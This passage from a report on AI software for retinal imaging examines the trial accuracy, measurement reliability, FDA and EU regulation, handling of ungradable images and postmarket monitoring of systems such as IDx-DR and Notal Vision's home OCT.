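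Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had the disease, and the system flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the 621 patients without the disease. The sensitivity was 87.2% and the specificity 90.7% after a statistical adjustment, which was made mainly because the team had deliberately recruited some patients with poorly controlled diabetes.

The paper reports that the system exceeded its targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Both estimates were above the targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. The formal test was whether sensitivity exceeded 75%, which it clearly did.

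An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to novice photographers, less selective recruitment and a stricter reference standard, since the graders saw more of the retina than the system did. Most of the research systems described earlier have been tested only in the laboratory, so their accuracy may fall similarly.

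The trial also shows that a referral can be correct without revealing what the system detected. OCT showed oedema at the centre of the macula in 19 patients. The system flagged 16 of them, although the graders could recognise the oedema in the photographs of only six. It probably flagged many of them because of other lesions. It also flagged 13 of the 26 patients with drusen or wasting of the pigment layer, which it isn't designed to detect. Some of these 13 may also have had retinopathy, or a detector may have mistaken drusen for exudates, which are also yellowish. A lesion map would help a doctor tell these cases apart.

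Abràmoff and colleagues argue that lesion detectors should reduce racial bias, because the signs of retinopathy are the same in every ethnic group. They found no significant effect of race on accuracy, but the system missed only 25 patients, too few for a sensitive test. The trial also didn't compare the system with a direct classifier, so it can't show whether the detectors were responsible for the result. It didn't test whether referrals led to earlier treatment or preserved patients' sight.

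### Measuring fluid at home

Notal Vision's home OCT system reports a measurement instead of a diagnosis. It is for people with neovascular AMD, in which returning fluid can be a reason for more treatment. Patients scan their own eyes, and software outlines dark spaces within and beneath the retina and calculates their total volume. The doctor can see the outlines on each slice, follow the volume over time and set an alert for when it reaches a chosen limit.

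The FDA authorised the system in May 2024. Its summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Notal Vision Home Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) System*, uses the term "hypo-reflective spaces" for the marker because some dark spaces are not fluid, and fluid does not always appear dark. Even a perfect outline of these spaces could therefore give the wrong volume of fluid.

Two studies supported the authorisation. In the first, 180 patients scanned themselves daily for five weeks. When a clinic scan taken within 24 hours showed fluid, graders found it on 86% of the home scans, and when the clinic scan showed none, they found none on 85%. The study aimed to show that both rates were above 80%. The first result met the statistical criterion and the second narrowly missed it. People read both sets of scans, so the comparison tested the home scanner and not the software's measurements.

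The second study compared the software's outlines with those of three graders, using scans from 336 patients.

| Reference | Dice score, software | Dice score, other two graders | Share of the reference area found by software | Share found by other two graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 and 0.55 | 53% | 61% and 70% |
| Grader 2 | 0.57 | 0.62 and 0.60 | 59% | 75% and 73% |
| Grader 3 | 0.52 | 0.55 and 0.60 | 48% | 63% and 54% |

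The software's Dice scores against each grader are almost as high as the graders' scores against one another. But it consistently found less of the area that a grader had marked than the other graders did, so it probably tends to underestimate the volume. The scores are low partly because the study left out eyes in which nothing was marked in either outline. Kumar and colleagues' study of pseudodrusen counted such cases as perfect agreement.

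Repeat scans of the same eye also gave different volumes. The typical variation was 6% to 25% of the volume for readings above 10 of the system's volume units, and 25% to 436% for readings below 10. If an eye's readings averaged 20 units and varied by 25%, about a third of them would be below 15 or above 25 even if the eye had not changed.

Under the official warnings, doctors should consider at least three days of results, look at the slices whatever the volume, and not use the system to make treatment decisions. The displayed outlines are essential to safe use because they let a doctor check whether a rise in volume is real.

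There is little evidence that the volumes improve care. In the first study, 51 patients had an extra clinic visit because of their home scans, and 26 of them received treatment. However, graders at a reading centre triggered these visits after seeing fluid on two consecutive days, without using the software's volumes. The study also had no comparison group to show whether earlier treatment preserved sight, and the FDA notes that it was not designed to test early detection.

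### Cup-to-disc ratios, drusen and atrophy

For more than a decade, doctors in the United States have had authorised software that reports these markers, but it runs on OCT scanners. In January 2012 the FDA cleared software for Zeiss's Cirrus scanner that, according to Innolitics, reports the vertical cup-to-disc ratio and the area and volume of bumps in the pigment layer. ZEISS's *Indispensable OCT-AMD and Geographic Atrophy Tool Kit* explains that these bumps correspond to drusen. The software also measures areas where extra light passes through the pigment layer, a sign of atrophy. Doctors interpret these measurements, and the software does not make a diagnosis from them.

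The supporting studies were small. Innolitics' *CIRRUS HD-OCT* reports that the software's atrophy-related areas differed from experts' by an average of 0.1 square millimetres in 52 eyes, but individual eyes varied much more, with a standard deviation of apparently 1.9 square millimetres. For the optic disc, Zeiss measured 282 healthy people to establish a normal range. A doctor can use that range to judge how unusual a cup-to-disc ratio is, but not whether an expert would have drawn the same cup. Clearance also doesn't make measurements interchangeable between scanners. Garzone and colleagues found that Cirrus measured about half the drusen volume that Spectralis did in intermediate AMD.

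Software that diagnoses from photographs is a separate category in the United States. The FDA's *TPLC* database classifies it as a "diabetic retinopathy detection device" and, in May 2026, listed three manufacturers for recent years: AEYE Health, Digital Diagnostics and Eyenuk. The FDA cleared iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR in July. Fierce Biotech's *iHealthScreen garners FDA nod* reported that month that the company was still seeking clearance for AMD and glaucoma. Tested on 845 adults, its AMD program had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 83%, according to OT's *Scientists test AI system for detecting AMD* (2026).

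In *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, Ong, Taribagil and colleagues (2025) found 36 approved programs for analysing eye images in the European Union, Australia or the United States. Of these, 35 had European approval and three had American. Eight detect several common diseases, typically diabetic retinopathy, AMD and glaucoma. Seven segment OCT scans, and one tracks how microaneurysms appear and disappear over time. The review classifies programs by purpose, so it does not establish how many show the user a cup-to-disc ratio or drusen size.

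The evidence behind European approvals is also hard to examine. Ong and colleagues found that only the FDA publishes summaries of the trials that support its decisions. Seven of the 36 programs had no published study of their performance, and manufacturers were involved in most of the 131 studies of the other 29. Only 11 studies let the software affect patients' care, all of them on screening for diabetic retinopathy. None tested whether an approved program's measurements of fluid or atrophy led to better treatment.

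FDA clearance may not cover every measurement a company offers. In 2023 the FDA cleared a product from Altris that Hutton's *FDA grants 510(k) clearance to Altris IMS platform* (2023) describes as a platform for managing images and data. In January 2025, Vision Monday's *Altris AI Introduces AI-Powered Fluid and GA Quantification Features* (2025) announced that the company had added measurements of fluid and atrophy. The FDA's database lists Altris under image management, which does not show that the agency has assessed the accuracy of those measurements.

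### What regulators require

The FDA's rules for retinal diagnostic software require the manufacturer to describe the algorithm to the agency and test the accuracy of every result the device reports. The label must state what the device outputs and whether the output is a category or a quantity. A manufacturer can meet these requirements with software that reports only "detected" or "not detected".

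Other American policies promote more explanation but do not require measurements either. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding transparency principles that encourage manufacturers to explain a device's purpose, performance, limits and, when possible, its logic. US law also exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a developer can't qualify for it by displaying a mask.

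The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. They generally exclude the lowest-risk class of device, which accounted for ten of the 35 European programs in Ong and colleagues' survey. The Act was originally due to apply these duties to medical devices from August 2027, and the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, so they were not yet in effect in late 2026. The Act does not specifically require lesion maps or intermediate measurements, so a manufacturer could try to comply with clear instructions and a well-explained referral result.

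### Ungradable images, new cameras and monitoring

Reported accuracy often leaves out patients for whom a device gives no result. In the IDx-DR trial, 33 patients with a reference grade got no answer because their photographs were too poor, and ten of them had the disease. The system's accuracy depends on what happens to these patients:

| Patients without a result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
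| Left out | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| All referred | 88.0% | 86.3% |
| None referred | 83.2% | 89.9% |

The first row gives the trial's results before adjustment, and the other rows are calculated from the trial's counts. The second row is closest to the intended use because the FDA tells clinics to retest or refer patients without a result. Innolitics' copy of the FDA summary gives the number of these patients as 38 instead of 33, but 38 is inconsistent with the 96.1% success rate in both documents.

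Such patients may also differ from the rest. Another 40 patients had no reference grade, which brought the number left out of the analysis to 73. Black patients made up 47% of these 73 but 28% of those included. Abràmoff and colleagues say race did not differ significantly between the groups, but a simple comparison of the two percentages suggests the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The published figures don't separate patients with poor photographs from those with no reference grade, so readers can't tell whether the system failed more often for Black patients.

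A clinic could easily have more failures than the trial did, because the trial's operators could try up to six times and nearly a quarter of patients needed drops to widen their pupils. In Notal's second study of home scanning, 57 of the 398 people enrolled left early because they could not calibrate the device, and people with poor sight were overrepresented among those who failed.

The FDA handles differences between cameras mainly by limiting which ones a clinic may use. IDx-DR is authorised for use with the Topcon NW400, and iPredict-DR with the iCare DRSPlus. AEYE-DS is cleared for both the NW400 and the Optomed Aurora, according to Innolitics. These limits are sensible, given how badly De Fauw and colleagues' OCT system initially performed on a new scanner. IDx-DR produced the same result on 234 of 235 sets of repeat photographs from 24 people, but the two cameras in that test were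 the same model, so the test doesn't show how well the system would work with a different one.

Monitoring after release provides very little information about accuracy. The FDA's database showed one report of possible harm in recent years, from 2025, for software that detects diabetic retinopathy. The report involved glaucoma and raised eye pressure, which the software is not meant to detect, and included no explanation of what had gone wrong. The FDA listed no reports for home OCT as of July 2026. It listed three reports and four recalls for image management software, but most software in that category has little to do with automated measurement.

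The small number of reports could mean that the devices are safe, or that nobody connected any harm with them. Patients whose retinopathy the software missed may not notice any loss of sight for years, and their doctors may then have no reason to revisit the original result. The database doesn't record how many people were examined with each device, so it can't provide an error rate.

Studies of routine use could fill this gap, but Ong and colleagues found only three in which the program had already been released and had affected patients' care. Scotland and Portugal have used such software in national screening for more than a decade, so the records for larger studies may already exist. Researchers would also need to record which version of the software was used for each patient. Only 27% of the 131 studies reported the version, so a clinic often cannot tell whether the published accuracy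 applies to the version it uses.
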